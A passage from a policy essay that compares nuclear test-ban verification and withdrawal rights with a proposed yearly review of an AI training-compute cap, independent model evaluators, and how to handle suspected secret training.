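Nuclear assessors ask whether the weapons still work without tests, and if they don't, that is a reason to leave the treaty. In a yearly review of a compute cap, reviewers would instead mainly have to ask whether models trained under it had become too capable, in which case the government should lower the cap. On Nesov's figures, a cap meant to prevent another Fable 5.0 would already have had to fall from just under 3 × 10^26 FLOP to just under 10^26. Kaplan's extra measures would be useful because reviewers who checked only training compute would miss that developers now need less of it to reach the same capability.

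The directors of the weapons laboratories assess weapons their own laboratories designed. An AI review could be more independent if it used outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, as Amodei recommends. Anthropic has started working with some. The evaluators would need to see unpublished research, which companies might resist for the same reason they keep their training figures secret.

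The right to withdraw would be the hardest of these to copy. It helped win over the Pentagon in 1995 because it addressed a specific worry, that an important warhead might develop a fault only a test could resolve. An AI leader's main worry would be that a rival was secretly training something better. Six months' notice, as in the test ban, would give both sides time to train large models before the agreement ended. Negotiators could require evidence of a violation before anyone left, but much of that evidence might be secret. The United States has accused China of a nuclear test in 2020 without publishing enough evidence to settle the matter, and hidden data centres could cause similar disputes.
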